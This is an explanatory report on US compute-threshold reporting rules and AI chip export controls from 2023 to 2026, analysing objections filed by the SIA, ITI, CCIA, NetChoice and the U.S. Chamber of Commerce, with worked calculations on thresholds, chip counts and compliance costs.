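# Technology trade associations' objections to compute thresholds and chip export rules

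## The five associations and the rules they answered

The United States government has tried to monitor or limit the development of powerful artificial intelligence through compute thresholds and chip export controls. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model, counted in operations (single additions or multiplications). A compute threshold is a number of operations, or of operations per second, above which a legal duty applies. Chip export controls require companies to get the government's permission before shipping certain chips abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces US export controls. It also began collecting reports from AI developers after President Biden ordered such reports in October 2023.

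Some companies fought these measures in their own names, but much of the formal opposition came from trade associations, nonprofit bodies that companies join and pay to lobby, testify and file legal comments for them. Companies treat this as a normal channel. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advised businesses affected by the latest chip rule to consider raising concerns "directly or through trade associations and other intermediaries". Five associations matter most in this dispute: the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), NetChoice and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. A recurring claim, the market-loss argument, is that limits on US exports send foreign customers to rival suppliers and so weaken the US lead. The weight this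 claim deserves depends partly on who is making it and what they sell.

### Whom the associations represent

The SIA has the narrowest membership and the most direct interest in chip exports. In comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) said its members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue. A month later, in *Testimony of David Isaacs*, Isaacs (2025) told a Senate committee that the association also represents nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Board of Directors* lists Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Broadcom, Micron and Qualcomm among the companies with board seats in 2024. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators, the specialized chips that the export rules target, and they lose a sale whenever BIS refuses a license. Other board members, such as Texas Instruments and Analog Devices, mostly sell less advanced parts.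 The SIA explained in its comments to BIS that they also have a stake, because an AI server holds many power chips and signal converters alongside its accelerators.

The SIA took in $16.0 million in 2024, about three times its 2016 revenue. About 95% of the 2024 total came from "program services" and none from contributions, according to ProPublica's *Semiconductor Industry Association*, a digest of the group's tax returns. Trade associations normally record members' dues under program services.

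ITI is broader. Flynn told the Senate Banking Committee that it represents 80 companies (*Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, 2026). Its revenue was $22.2 million in the year to November 2024, according to ProPublica's *Information Technology Industry Council Ltd*, and 78% of that, or $17.3 million, came from dues, according to Association Insight's *Information Technology Industry Council*. Telecomlive's *AI safeguards* lists Nvidia, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI among its members. These companies are at different points in one supply chain. Nvidia sells accelerators, Amazon buys them and rents out computing time, and OpenAI uses computing time to train models. A reporting duty on large training runs falls on OpenAI, while an export limit falls first on Nvidia and then on Amazon's data centers abroad. An association that represents all of them will probably find it easier to ask for a better rule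 than to say which member should bear the burden.

CCIA represents internet, communications and computing companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, and is funded mainly by their dues. Several members train very large models and run data centers in many countries, so both reporting thresholds and export limits affect them. CCIA often works with NetChoice. The two jointly sued to block Florida's and Texas's laws on how platforms moderate content, according to NetChoice's *About Us* page.

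NetChoice began as a coalition of online businesses that faced barriers to selling over the internet. Its members include Meta, Google and Amazon. Unlike the other associations, it declares a political philosophy, listing "limited government" among its principles and crediting "light-touch regulation" for the internet's success. Its finances also differ from theirs. Revenue was $3.2 million in 2020, $34.1 million in 2022 and $15.3 million in 2023, almost all of it recorded as contributions, according to ProPublica's *Netchoice*. Siviq, a site that compiles nonprofits' filings, lists $22.6 million for 2024. The label "contributions" may be only a bookkeeping choice, but ordinary dues seldom rise tenfold and then fall by half, so the swings suggest that members pay for particular campaigns as they arise.

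The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents businesses across industries and is funded by company dues and contributions. Most of its members do not design accelerators or train large models. They buy AI services, or expect to, and they care about the price and supply of those services and about the precedent that a new federal reporting requirement might set for other industries.

These associations overlap considerably. John Neuffer, the SIA's president, ran global policy at ITI until 2015. USITO (2026), which represents US technology companies in China, lists the SIA, ITI and the Chamber among the associations it serves, along with about 40 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Three of the five associations therefore have a standing interest in trade with China, the country that the export rules mainly target. That interest is a reason to check their predictions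 of lost markets against sales figures, though it does not make their arguments wrong.

The associations' interests also diverge, sometimes over a single rule. The 2025 export rule offered large cloud companies a way to build data centers around the world under one approval, as validated end users, which are operators that BIS has cleared in advance to receive controlled chips. Chip makers would rather have many customers than a few powerful ones, and the SIA objected that this provision seemed designed to create "a global oligopoly" of a few large cloud providers. Companies such as Amazon and Google, which belong to the associations on the cloud side of the industry, are best placed to profit from such an arrangement.

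An association's statement is poor evidence of what any single member thinks. When President Biden signed his AI order on October 30, 2023, NetChoice's vice president, Carl Szabo, called it an "AI red tape wish list". Axios noted that Meta, Google and Amazon, all NetChoice members, also belonged to industry groups that had welcomed the order. TechNet's president, Linda Moore, praised the order, saying it "will strengthen America's AI leadership". Senior executives of Google and Amazon now sit on TechNet's council. Google's own statement that day was milder than either group's. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the company was reviewing the order and was confident that its existing practices would fit. A company that pays for several associations can be represented by both critics and supporters of the same policy, and need not choose between them until the details become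 clear.

### Counting operations

The 2023 order used two thresholds that measure different things. One was an amount: 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, spent on training a single model. The other was a speed: 10^20 operations per second, as the theoretical maximum of a computing cluster, which is a set of machines in one data center that a fast network joins together. Dividing the amount by the speed gives the time that a cluster exactly at the second threshold needs to train a model exactly at the first:

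10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

No cluster works at its theoretical maximum for days on end, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and machines fail. If the cluster achieves 40% of its maximum, the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

At 40% use, a cluster that just meets the speed threshold could train a model above 10^26 operations in about a month. But either threshold can apply without the other. A cluster a tenth as fast falls below the speed threshold, yet it could train the same model in about 290 days. Conversely, a cloud company that owns a very fast cluster would have to report it even if its customers ran only small jobs. The operations threshold burdens developers, and the speed threshold burdens data center owners. A company that only designs and sells chips has little to report under either,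 so the SIA has less reason than ITI or CCIA to fight a reporting rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the 10^26 figure again in its 2025 export rule. Above that threshold, exporting the weights of a closed model (the learned numbers that make up the model, which its developer keeps private) would require permission, according to the bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

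### Measuring chips: total processing performance

US export rules measure a single chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can run per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each number). The rules include bit length because an operation on short numbers is less work than one on long numbers, and most AI chips run about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long.

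Nvidia's H100, a processor that AI developers bought in very large numbers from 2023 onward, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800 TPP.

On 8-bit numbers the same chip performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 comes to practically the same total. (Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, for a mode that skips over zeros in the data. TPP leaves that mode out.)

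The 2023 order did not specify a bit length for its cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s if the operations are on 16-bit numbers, but only about 50,500 if they are on 8-bit numbers. It would therefore have been unclear whether the threshold covered a cloud company with 70,000 of these chips.

TPP removes that ambiguity and makes the export limits comparable with each other. The 2025 rule capped a middle-tier country at 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 H100s, and the November 2026 rule applies from 12 million TPP, equal to about 760. The 2025 cap is close to the cluster threshold in the 2023 order, which was 10^20 operations per second. For 8-bit numbers, that is 800 million TPP. A single owner would therefore have had to report at home in 2023 roughly the same quantity that a whole country could receive under ordinary licenses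 in 2025, whether or not BIS intended the match.

### Proposed rules, interim final rules and comments

BIS used two kinds of rule in this dispute, and they differed in how much objectors could still hope to change before companies had to comply. A proposed rule is a draft with no legal force. The agency takes written comments from the public and must issue a final rule before anyone has to comply. BIS's September 2024 plan to require quarterly reports from AI developers was a proposed rule. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) appeared on September 11 and gave the public until October 11 to comment. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025 and BIS never issued a final version, so no company ever had to file a quarterly report under it.

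The export rule of January 2025, known as the diffusion rule, was an interim final rule, meaning that it took legal effect before the public had commented. The agency still invites comments on such a rule and may amend it afterwards, but companies have to plan as though it will stay. The diffusion rule's comment period was to close on May 15, 2025, the day companies had to start complying. The SIA filed its comments a month early so that the new administration would have time to act on them.

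The chip rule of November 2026 gave even less warning. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS published it on November 19 with immediate effect and will take comments until January 19, 2027. Data centers that already supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, or in other places the rule covers, have 90 days, until February 17, to obtain a license. BIS will have about four weeks after comments close to revise the rule before that deadline.

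An agency may reject an objection that every commenter shares. For most federal regulations, though, the Administrative Procedure Act requires the agency to consider comments and answer the significant ones, and a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious problem. Commenters on chip exports have much less legal leverage. BIS issued the diffusion rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export controls from both those procedures and the usual court review. The 2024 proposal rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. Rules under that act are also exempt from the usual procedures, but the act requires a comment period of at least 30 days, and BIS gave 30.

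An association that writes to BIS about chips can therefore try to persuade, but it has little power to compel an answer. It can show that a definition does not work, supply trade data that the agency lacks, or put an argument on the public record for members of Congress or a later administration to use. In the latest case, it may not even be writing to the people who made the decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

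The fate of the diffusion rule is the best evidence that protest can work, though it is hard to say whose protest worked. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. By then a new president with a declared dislike of AI regulation had taken office, and Morrison Foerster report that foreign partners and allies had objected along with industry. The rule stayed on the books for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which provisions still applied until BIS formally rescinded most of it in the rule of November 2026.

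### The sequence of events

The later sections refer to these measures by the short names given here.

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order), which requires reports on large AI models and computing clusters.
- September 11, 2024: BIS publishes a proposed rule (the 2024 proposal) that would make those reports quarterly.
- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes an interim final rule (the diffusion rule) that sets worldwide licensing and country caps for advanced AI chips.
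- May 2025: BIS withdraws its support for the diffusion rule and announces that it will not enforce it.
- November 19, 2026: BIS publishes an interim final rule (the November 2026 rule) on remote access to advanced chips and on chip exports to several more countries.

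## Reporting above a compute threshold: the 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

The 2023 order required developers of very large AI models to report their work, but not to get permission for it. Section 4.2 of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to, had to describe their current and planned training, state who owned and held the model's weights, and explain how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it could do. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

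The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its abilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control. Nobody can test those abilities before the model exists, so the order also set thresholds that would apply until Commerce chose its own. The threshold for training runs was 10^26 operations, but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Computing clusters had a separate threshold based on speed.

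The order relied on the Defense Production Act for its authority. BIS already used the act to survey industries that supply the military. In the Federal Register notice for its 2024 proposal, BIS later argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would need to build large models into their products. It said the government therefore had to know how many such models existed, how reliable they were and how well their owners guarded them. On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified.

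### First reactions to the order

NetChoice rejected the whole order. In NetChoice's *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, Szabo predicted that the order would keep out new competitors and put any AI investment "at risk of being shut down at the whims of government bureaucrats". He named no provision that would do this, and the reporting duties could not, because they gave Commerce no power to stop a training run or delay a release.

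The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was much more favorable. Its statement in *AI EO Timeline* (2023) called the order a step toward a risk-based framework and praised its plans for skilled immigration and technical standards. The Chamber objected that short, overlapping deadlines would leave outsiders too little time to advise the agencies. It also warned that the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau might use the order to justify exceeding the powers Congress gave them. The statement did not mention the reporting duties.

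CCIA (2023) did not object to them either. Its press release that day was mostly about copyright, and its only request on AI regulation was for a "thoughtful, risk-based approach". The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which is not one of the five, told reporters it supported the order at "top level" but found its requirements poorly matched to the risks, according to FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order*.

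ITI came closest to addressing the substance of the order. Two weeks after it was issued, Lang (2023), in *Written Testimony of Courtney Lang*, told a House subcommittee that ITI welcomed the attempt to balance innovation with accountability but had questions about using the Defense Production Act to compel disclosure. ITI wanted to know who within Commerce would collect the information, for what purpose, and how they would protect it. Lang also doubted that computing power is "necessarily an indicator of risk". BIS could answer the three questions by writing a better rule, but the doubt about compute concerned the design of the threshold, and other critics raised it a year later.

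### NetChoice on cloud customers

The order also directed Commerce to write a rule for cloud companies, under separate emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks. American providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who used their machines to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. NetChoice (2024) filed a comment on this rule in April 2024. The rule had a different legal basis from the reporting rule for developers and applied to different companies, though people sometimes confuse the two.

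NetChoice argued that a model's size is a poor sign of danger, and that even very large models are not "inherently concerning". It said cloud companies should instead report known or suspected malicious conduct, whether or not it involves AI. That is a coherent alternative, but it gives up the rule's main aim, which was to learn about a worrying training run before anyone had misused the model.

In the comment, NetChoice also made an early version of the market-loss argument. It warned, without giving figures, that many customers "might shift to foreign IaaS providers" (cloud companies) to escape American oversight. This warning was about the identity checks, which would have applied to ordinary foreign customers. The training reports would have covered very few of them, because under the order's default conditions a foreign customer's run counted only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and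 took place on a cluster above the speed threshold. The warning is therefore weak evidence against compute thresholds, even if it was right about identity checks.

Two features of the comment make it less persuasive. NetChoice wrote that "We do not need an 'FDA for AI'", yet its footnotes cite an article called *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* and another called *An FDA for Algorithms*. In the last of the comment's four parts, NetChoice attacked Microsoft at length over its security failures and its hold on federal agencies. The criticism had a basis, since a government review board had just found Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". But the rule did not concern which software federal agencies buy, and two of NetChoice's members, Amazon and Google, compete with Microsoft for cloud customers.

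### What the 2024 proposal would have changed

The 2024 proposal would have made the January 2024 survey a regular requirement. Each quarter, a company would email BIS a list of any training runs or clusters above the thresholds that were under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any answer BIS found incomplete, and 7 days to provide any further clarification. A company with nothing more to report would confirm this for seven quarters and could then stop.

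BIS kept both main thresholds but proposed counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. A cluster's machines would no longer have to be in one data center, and the network joining them would have to carry more than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100. BIS still did not specify a bit length, so the cluster threshold remained ambiguous.

CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce both filed comments on October 11, 2024, the deadline. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* began by saying that the association "understands and appreciates" what BIS was trying to do. The Chamber (2024) was less warm but no more hostile. Neither group asked BIS to withdraw the proposal or change the threshold.

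| Issue | 2024 proposal | CCIA's request | Chamber's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every quarter | Every six or twelve months | Every twelve months |
| Time to answer questions | 30 days | 60 days | None made |
| Clusters already reported | Unclear | A short confirmation | Clarify the duty |
| Security | Notices by email; reports confidential by law | Published security rules, less data, a safer channel than email | Confidential, secure storage |
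| Public records requests | No explicit exemption | Explicit exemption | Exemption |
| Counting compute | A few conventions | Consistent guidance, drawing on industry's method | None made |

These two comments do not show what the other three associations thought of the proposal. ITI's testimony and NetChoice's cloud comment came before it, and the SIA's 2025 comments were about chip exports.

BIS could have granted most of these requests easily. One added sentence could have settled the request about clusters already reported. The introduction to the proposal described a "simple notification" for companies with no changes, but the draft regulation covered only acquiring a cluster, not continuing to own one. The worry about secrecy was also reasonable, because the answers would have described where the largest clusters were and how developers guarded their weights, which is information that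 could help a thief. SIIA (2024) pointed out that encrypting an attachment does little good if the password is sent to the same inbox. The Defense Production Act already restricted disclosure, so an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, would mainly have removed doubt.

Less frequent reports could leave gaps, because each notice would cover only the next six months. With annual notices, a company could plan a run after filing, carry it out in the second half of the year and report it only once it was over. This could easily happen, since a cluster at the speed threshold needs about a month for a run of 10^26 operations. CCIA's six-month option would have preserved the early warning, because each notice would have covered the period until the next. The Chamber's annual schedule would have lost part of that warning unless BIS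 also lengthened the period each notice covered, which the Chamber did not suggest.

### The burden in hours and dollars

BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. CCIA and the Chamber both divided the first number by the second:

5,000 hours ÷ 15 companies = 333 hours per company per year, or about 83 per quarter.

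The figure of 333 hours per company is closer to a minimum than to the "maximum" that the Chamber said BIS expected, because each company would spend 1,000 hours if the total were fixed and only five had to report. Both associations said that the burden would be far higher or that BIS had understated it, but neither offered its own estimate. The Chamber said the work would involve the staff who run the computing infrastructure, build models, test them and forecast customers' demand, as well as lawyers for all of them.

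If the critics were right that the estimate of reporting time was too low, and it was low by a factor of ten, each company would spend 3,333 hours a year on reporting, less than the work of two full-time employees. To convert this to dollars and compare it with the cost of training, we assume that staff time costs $200 an hour and an H100 costs $2 an hour. At 40% of its 16-bit speed, an H100 needs about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, so a run exactly at the threshold costs about $140 million in computing alone.

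- BIS's estimate: 333 hours × $200 = about $67,000, or 0.05% of the run.
- Ten times the estimate: 3,333 hours × $200 = about $667,000, or 0.5% of the run.
- Ten times the estimate, with every hour at an assumed law-firm rate of $1,000: about $3.3 million, or 2.4% of the run.

Even the last figure would probably not change a decision to train a model. The calculation leaves out the cost of a leak and the time taken from red-team testing, since the few people who can answer questions about the tests should also be running them. These are better reasons to handle the reports securely and shorten the questionnaire than to require no reports.

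NetChoice said the order could deter new entrants, and SIIA said the same of the proposal. But BIS described all the companies within reach as "well-resourced", and a newcomer would not have to report until it planned to spend something like $140 million on one run or to acquire tens of thousands of chips. At that scale, a few hundred thousand dollars of paperwork is a minor expense. A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, and BIS expected the number to grow, though it also expected to update the threshold. An investor might reasonably fear that reporting was a first step toward licensing, but BIS had not proposed licensing.

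The argument would have been much stronger against the threshold for biological models. At the same assumed price, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, which a start-up or a university laboratory could afford. BIS set these models aside for a separate survey, and neither CCIA nor the Chamber mentioned them.

### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, made the fullest case against the threshold. It supported collecting data on the AI industry but argued that some compute-intensive models pose little threat, while a more efficient model could be more capable and more dangerous yet go unreported. It said BIS should instead use performance thresholds and revise them as models improve, in line with draft guidelines from the government's own AI Safety Institute. It added that it is often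 unclear who "owns" a model's weights in open-source projects, which have many informal contributors in several countries.

The criticism is correct that a count of operations measures only the work that went into training, not the resulting model's performance. But a developer can estimate the compute for a run months ahead, whereas it can measure performance only once at least part of the training is done. A rule that covers plans for the next six months therefore needs something like compute to determine who must report. BIS would then have judged the model from the red-team results, which are evidence of performance.

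Compute works reasonably well as a filter for reporting if its mistakes do little harm. When the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses hundreds or thousands of hours. When it misses a dangerous one, the government gets no warning, which should worry people more. That risk is a reason to add a performance test to the compute threshold. It gives little support for dropping the threshold and none for less frequent reporting.

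Supporters of the rule saw the same gap and wanted more reporting. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Chaudhry accepted that developers were learning to get more from less hardware, and concluded that BIS should watch the hardware more closely, through a registry of large chip collections and eventually through checks built into the chips. The institute also wanted developers to report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week and to submit raw red-team data, because averages can hide the rare results that matter most.

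*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, also warned that quarterly notices could miss sudden breakthroughs. It asked for extra reports between quarters and a voluntary reporting channel for employees and outsiders. The registry and the raw data would have made the rule considerably more expensive, but a one-week notice of a surprising result would not have. That notice would also have addressed the weakness of a fixed schedule better than any choice between three, six and twelve months.

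The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the proposal and urged Congress to authorize it explicitly. Such a law would have addressed ITI's doubt about the Defense Production Act and made the reporting requirement harder for the next president to remove.

### After the revocation

Congress did not act in time, and the reporting duty ended with the order in January 2025. Commerce's spring 2025 agenda still listed the 2024 proposal at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). A law firm's summary of a later agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026), does not list it among either the pending or the withdrawn rules. The summary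 covers only rules that affect trade, so the omission does not prove that BIS has formally dropped the proposal, but nothing suggests that BIS plans to finish it.

The federal government has since tried another way to oversee the largest models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invites developers to give security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The review is voluntary and the government cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto licensing system under an unpublished framework, which left outsiders unable to tell which models it covered. The 10^26 threshold was at least public, so a company could work out whether it applied.

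California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act still use the threshold of 10^26 training operations to define the models they cover. California counts later fine-tuning toward the total, which the 2024 proposal left vague. Both states impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which largely resolves the worry about start-ups.

ITI's president, Jason Oxman, has urged the U.S. president and Congress to set a national standard that overrides state AI laws, according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'*. He is objecting to having many regulators, so ITI could still accept a 10^26 threshold in a federal law. The 2024 comments from CCIA and the Chamber don't establish what either thinks of the state laws. Neither association objected to the threshold when it triggered a confidential report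 to BIS, but the states require developers to publish their safety frameworks.

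## The 2025 diffusion rule: country caps, tiers and licenses

The diffusion rule could stop a sale, whereas under the reporting rules the government would have learned who was training large models. From May 15, 2025, a company would have needed a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the locations of the buyer and its parent company and on how much computing power the buyer wanted.

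### How the rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied mainly to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. It divided countries into three groups, usually called tiers.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 other places, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Buyers there could still get chips without a license if they certified that they would not resell them to companies from outside the tier, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a closed model above 10^26 operations. The buyer's parent company also had to be based in the tier, so an Indian company's data center in Germany would not have qualified.

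The bottom tier consisted of China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. The rule left the strict limits on them unchanged. All other countries were in the middle tier, where a buyer had four ways to get chips:

- Small orders: a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license, as long as the exporter notified BIS.
- Ordinary licenses: BIS could approve these until the total for the buyer's country reached 790 million TPP, a cap that covered 2025 to 2027. After that it would normally refuse. A government could double its country's cap through an arrangement with the United States, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.
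- National validated end users: a company that met strict security standards could build up the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips in a country by the end of 2027.
- Universal validated end users: a company based in the top tier could build data centers across the middle tier under one approval. It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and less than 7% in any one middle-tier country, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains.

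Validated status was hard to get. The requirements in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* included FedRAMP High, the strictest federal security standard for unclassified cloud services, as well as checks on owners, suppliers and staff.

### The case for a worldwide rule

BIS began restricting chip exports to China in October 2022, and a year later it extended the restrictions to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. But exporters still needed no license to sell to other buyers in many countries, so BIS did not review those sales, even though some of the buyers might have concealed a Chinese parent company. In the diffusion rule, BIS cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. A worldwide license requirement would let it examine any large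 order and refuse suspicious ones.

The evidence of smuggling is a good argument for licenses but a weaker one for country caps, because a smuggler can divert the first thousand chips that enter a country as easily as the last thousand. BIS also wanted the caps to keep the largest training clusters in countries it considered low-risk, and to get data center owners elsewhere to accept its security conditions in return for validated status.

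The rule had support from both parties in Congress. Eleven days before BIS released it, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP urged Commerce to "move forward with this important action" in their *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines* (2025). They wanted the rule to be stricter and proposed, among other things, denying advanced American chips to any country that hosts a Chinese military base. BIS did not adopt that test. It put Djibouti, which has hosted a Chinese naval base since 2017, in the middle tier with the same cap as the other countries in that tier.

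### Converting the limits into chips

The country cap equaled about 50,000 H100s. The small-order limit, converted in the same way, was far lower:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 1,700 H100s a year for a small buyer.

A company that obtained a country's entire cap and ran the chips as a single cluster at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. A buyer with 1,700 H100s would need 4.7 years. The small-order exception was therefore far too small for training the largest models, as BIS intended, but the country cap was enough to train one.

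The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) objected that the small-order limit was already out of date. Some of its members had seen the TPP of their products rise almost fourfold in two years. But the rule limited total TPP, so a more powerful chip reduces the number of chips a buyer can have without changing the amount of computation:

| Limit | TPP | H100s | Chips four times as powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
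| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 425 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 12,500 |
| Country cap after doubling | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| National validated end user, by end of 2027 | 5.1 billion | 320,000 | 80,000 |

Faster chips alone do not make the limit stricter, because a buyer with 425 of the newer chips can do the same work as a buyer with 1,700 H100s, probably for less money and electricity.

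Part of the complaint is still valid, because customers' needs also grow. A hospital group or a bank that could manage with 26.9 million TPP in 2025 might need twice that in 2027 to run larger models, even if it had no intention of training one. BIS expected leading developers to keep multiplying the scale of their training every year. If the aim was to keep small buyers a fixed distance behind those developers, BIS could have raised the limit each year, as it did for national validated end users, without weakening security.

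A fixed limit makes more sense if the worry is what a given amount of computation can do. A model that could help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous after others have trained larger ones, and better training methods tend to reduce the computation needed to train such a model. BIS used both ideas.

### The SIA's other objections

The SIA complained, correctly, that India and Luxembourg would have the same cap, because the rule set one default for every middle-tier country. A cap of 50,000 H100s is about one chip for every 14 people in Luxembourg and one for every 29,000 in India. BIS could reply that a cluster able to train a frontier model is the same size in either country, but that is a reason to limit each cluster or company. A national total makes an Indian bank and an Indian university compete for the same allowance even if neither could train such a model. India could still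 have exceeded the cap, since a single Indian company with validated status could have obtained more than six times the national amount.

The SIA also warned that one large cloud company could use up a country's cap and leave nothing for its competitors. According to BIS's published answers, chips shipped to companies with validated status did not count toward the cap, and the large cloud companies were the most likely to qualify. The warning therefore applied mainly to the months before BIS approved their applications and to big buyers that never qualified. The SIA expected applicants to rush to apply and ask for more chips than they needed, but the rule required a purchase order or contract for the actual quantity, which would have made hoarding expensive.

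Its complaint about a "global oligopoly" of cloud providers was more persuasive, because the 7% limit allowed larger companies more chips. A provider with the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide could place almost 70,000 in one middle-tier country, more than the country's entire cap. One with 50,000 could place fewer than 3,500 there as a universal validated end user. Above a worldwide total of about 714,000 H100s (50,000 ÷ 0.07), one company's allowance exceeded the amount available to all ordinary applicants together. A smaller provider could still apply for ordinary licenses but would have had to share the cap. This advantage resulted directly from the exemption that answers the previous objection, since chips that did not count toward the cap could not use it up.

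The most technical complaint concerned chips still in production. A manufacturer may make a wafer (a disc that holds many unfinished chips) in one country, package the chips in another and assemble them into servers in a third. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published the day after the diffusion rule, presumed that wafers made with advanced processes were for data center chips. The SIA argued that, under this presumption, the same computing power would count again in each country. In its hypothetical example, 0.9 million TPP (total processing performance) would count as 2.7 million.

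Most shipments between factories would probably not have counted toward the caps, because only TPP that BIS approved under a license counted, and the rule had an exception for manufacturing. Private companies in the top and middle tiers could receive chips for development, production or storage without a license, unless their parent company was in the bottom tier. If these shipments had counted, the flaw would have been serious, since a factory that packaged 50,000 H100s for export could have used up its country's cap even if none of them stayed there. The SIA did not mention the exception when it described the double counting. It did object elsewhere that the exception left out repair and refurbishment, which is a fair criticism of a much smaller problem.

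The SIA said that "more than twenty" NATO allies were inexplicably in the middle tier. The correct number is 19, including Poland, Czechia, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states, since the top tier included 13 of NATO's 32 members, counting the United States. The miscount does not affect the argument. BIS said it chose top-tier countries that had measures against diversion and companies likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests, but those criteria were too general for an ally in the middle tier to tell where it fell short.

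The SIA wanted BIS to use its existing lists of low-risk countries, groups A:5 and A:6. That would have moved Poland and Singapore to a higher tier. Morrison Foerster reports that Singapore is one of five countries for which BIS added license requirements in November 2026 because of the risk of diversion. The existing lists are simpler for exporters to follow, but BIS did not draw them up with AI chips in mind.

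BIS could have granted several smaller requests with little downside. The SIA said the cap made no allowance for replacing failed chips one for one, although a replacement adds no computing power. It also wanted the small-order exception to cover sales through distributors when the manufacturer knew the final customer. It said manufacturers usually do know, because they have to plan the data center's network and power supply. BIS had reason to be careful about distributor sales because it was trying to uncover hidden buyers, but it could have required the exporter to name the customer.

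Near the end of its comments, the SIA noted that companies could use AI chips remotely without possessing them, and that chip makers could not control this. The gap was real, and BIS tried to close it in November 2026. The remark also shifted attention from the companies that make chips to those that rent them out.

### The objection to process

The associations began protesting before they saw the final text. On December 20, 2024, CCIA, ITI, the SIA, TechNet and SIIA sent a joint letter to the White House (SIIA, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework*, 2024). They objected to the reported country caps, the lack of consultation and the burden on BIS, which they doubted had enough staff to run a worldwide licensing system.

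They also said exporters would have to add up global sales, including those of foreign competitors, to know whether a country had reached its cap. The published rule removed most of that problem because BIS committed to keeping the count and posting it online. TechNet (2025) still repeated the claim in March. The claim was better founded for small orders, because the annual limit applied to each buyer and one seller might not know what another had shipped to that buyer.

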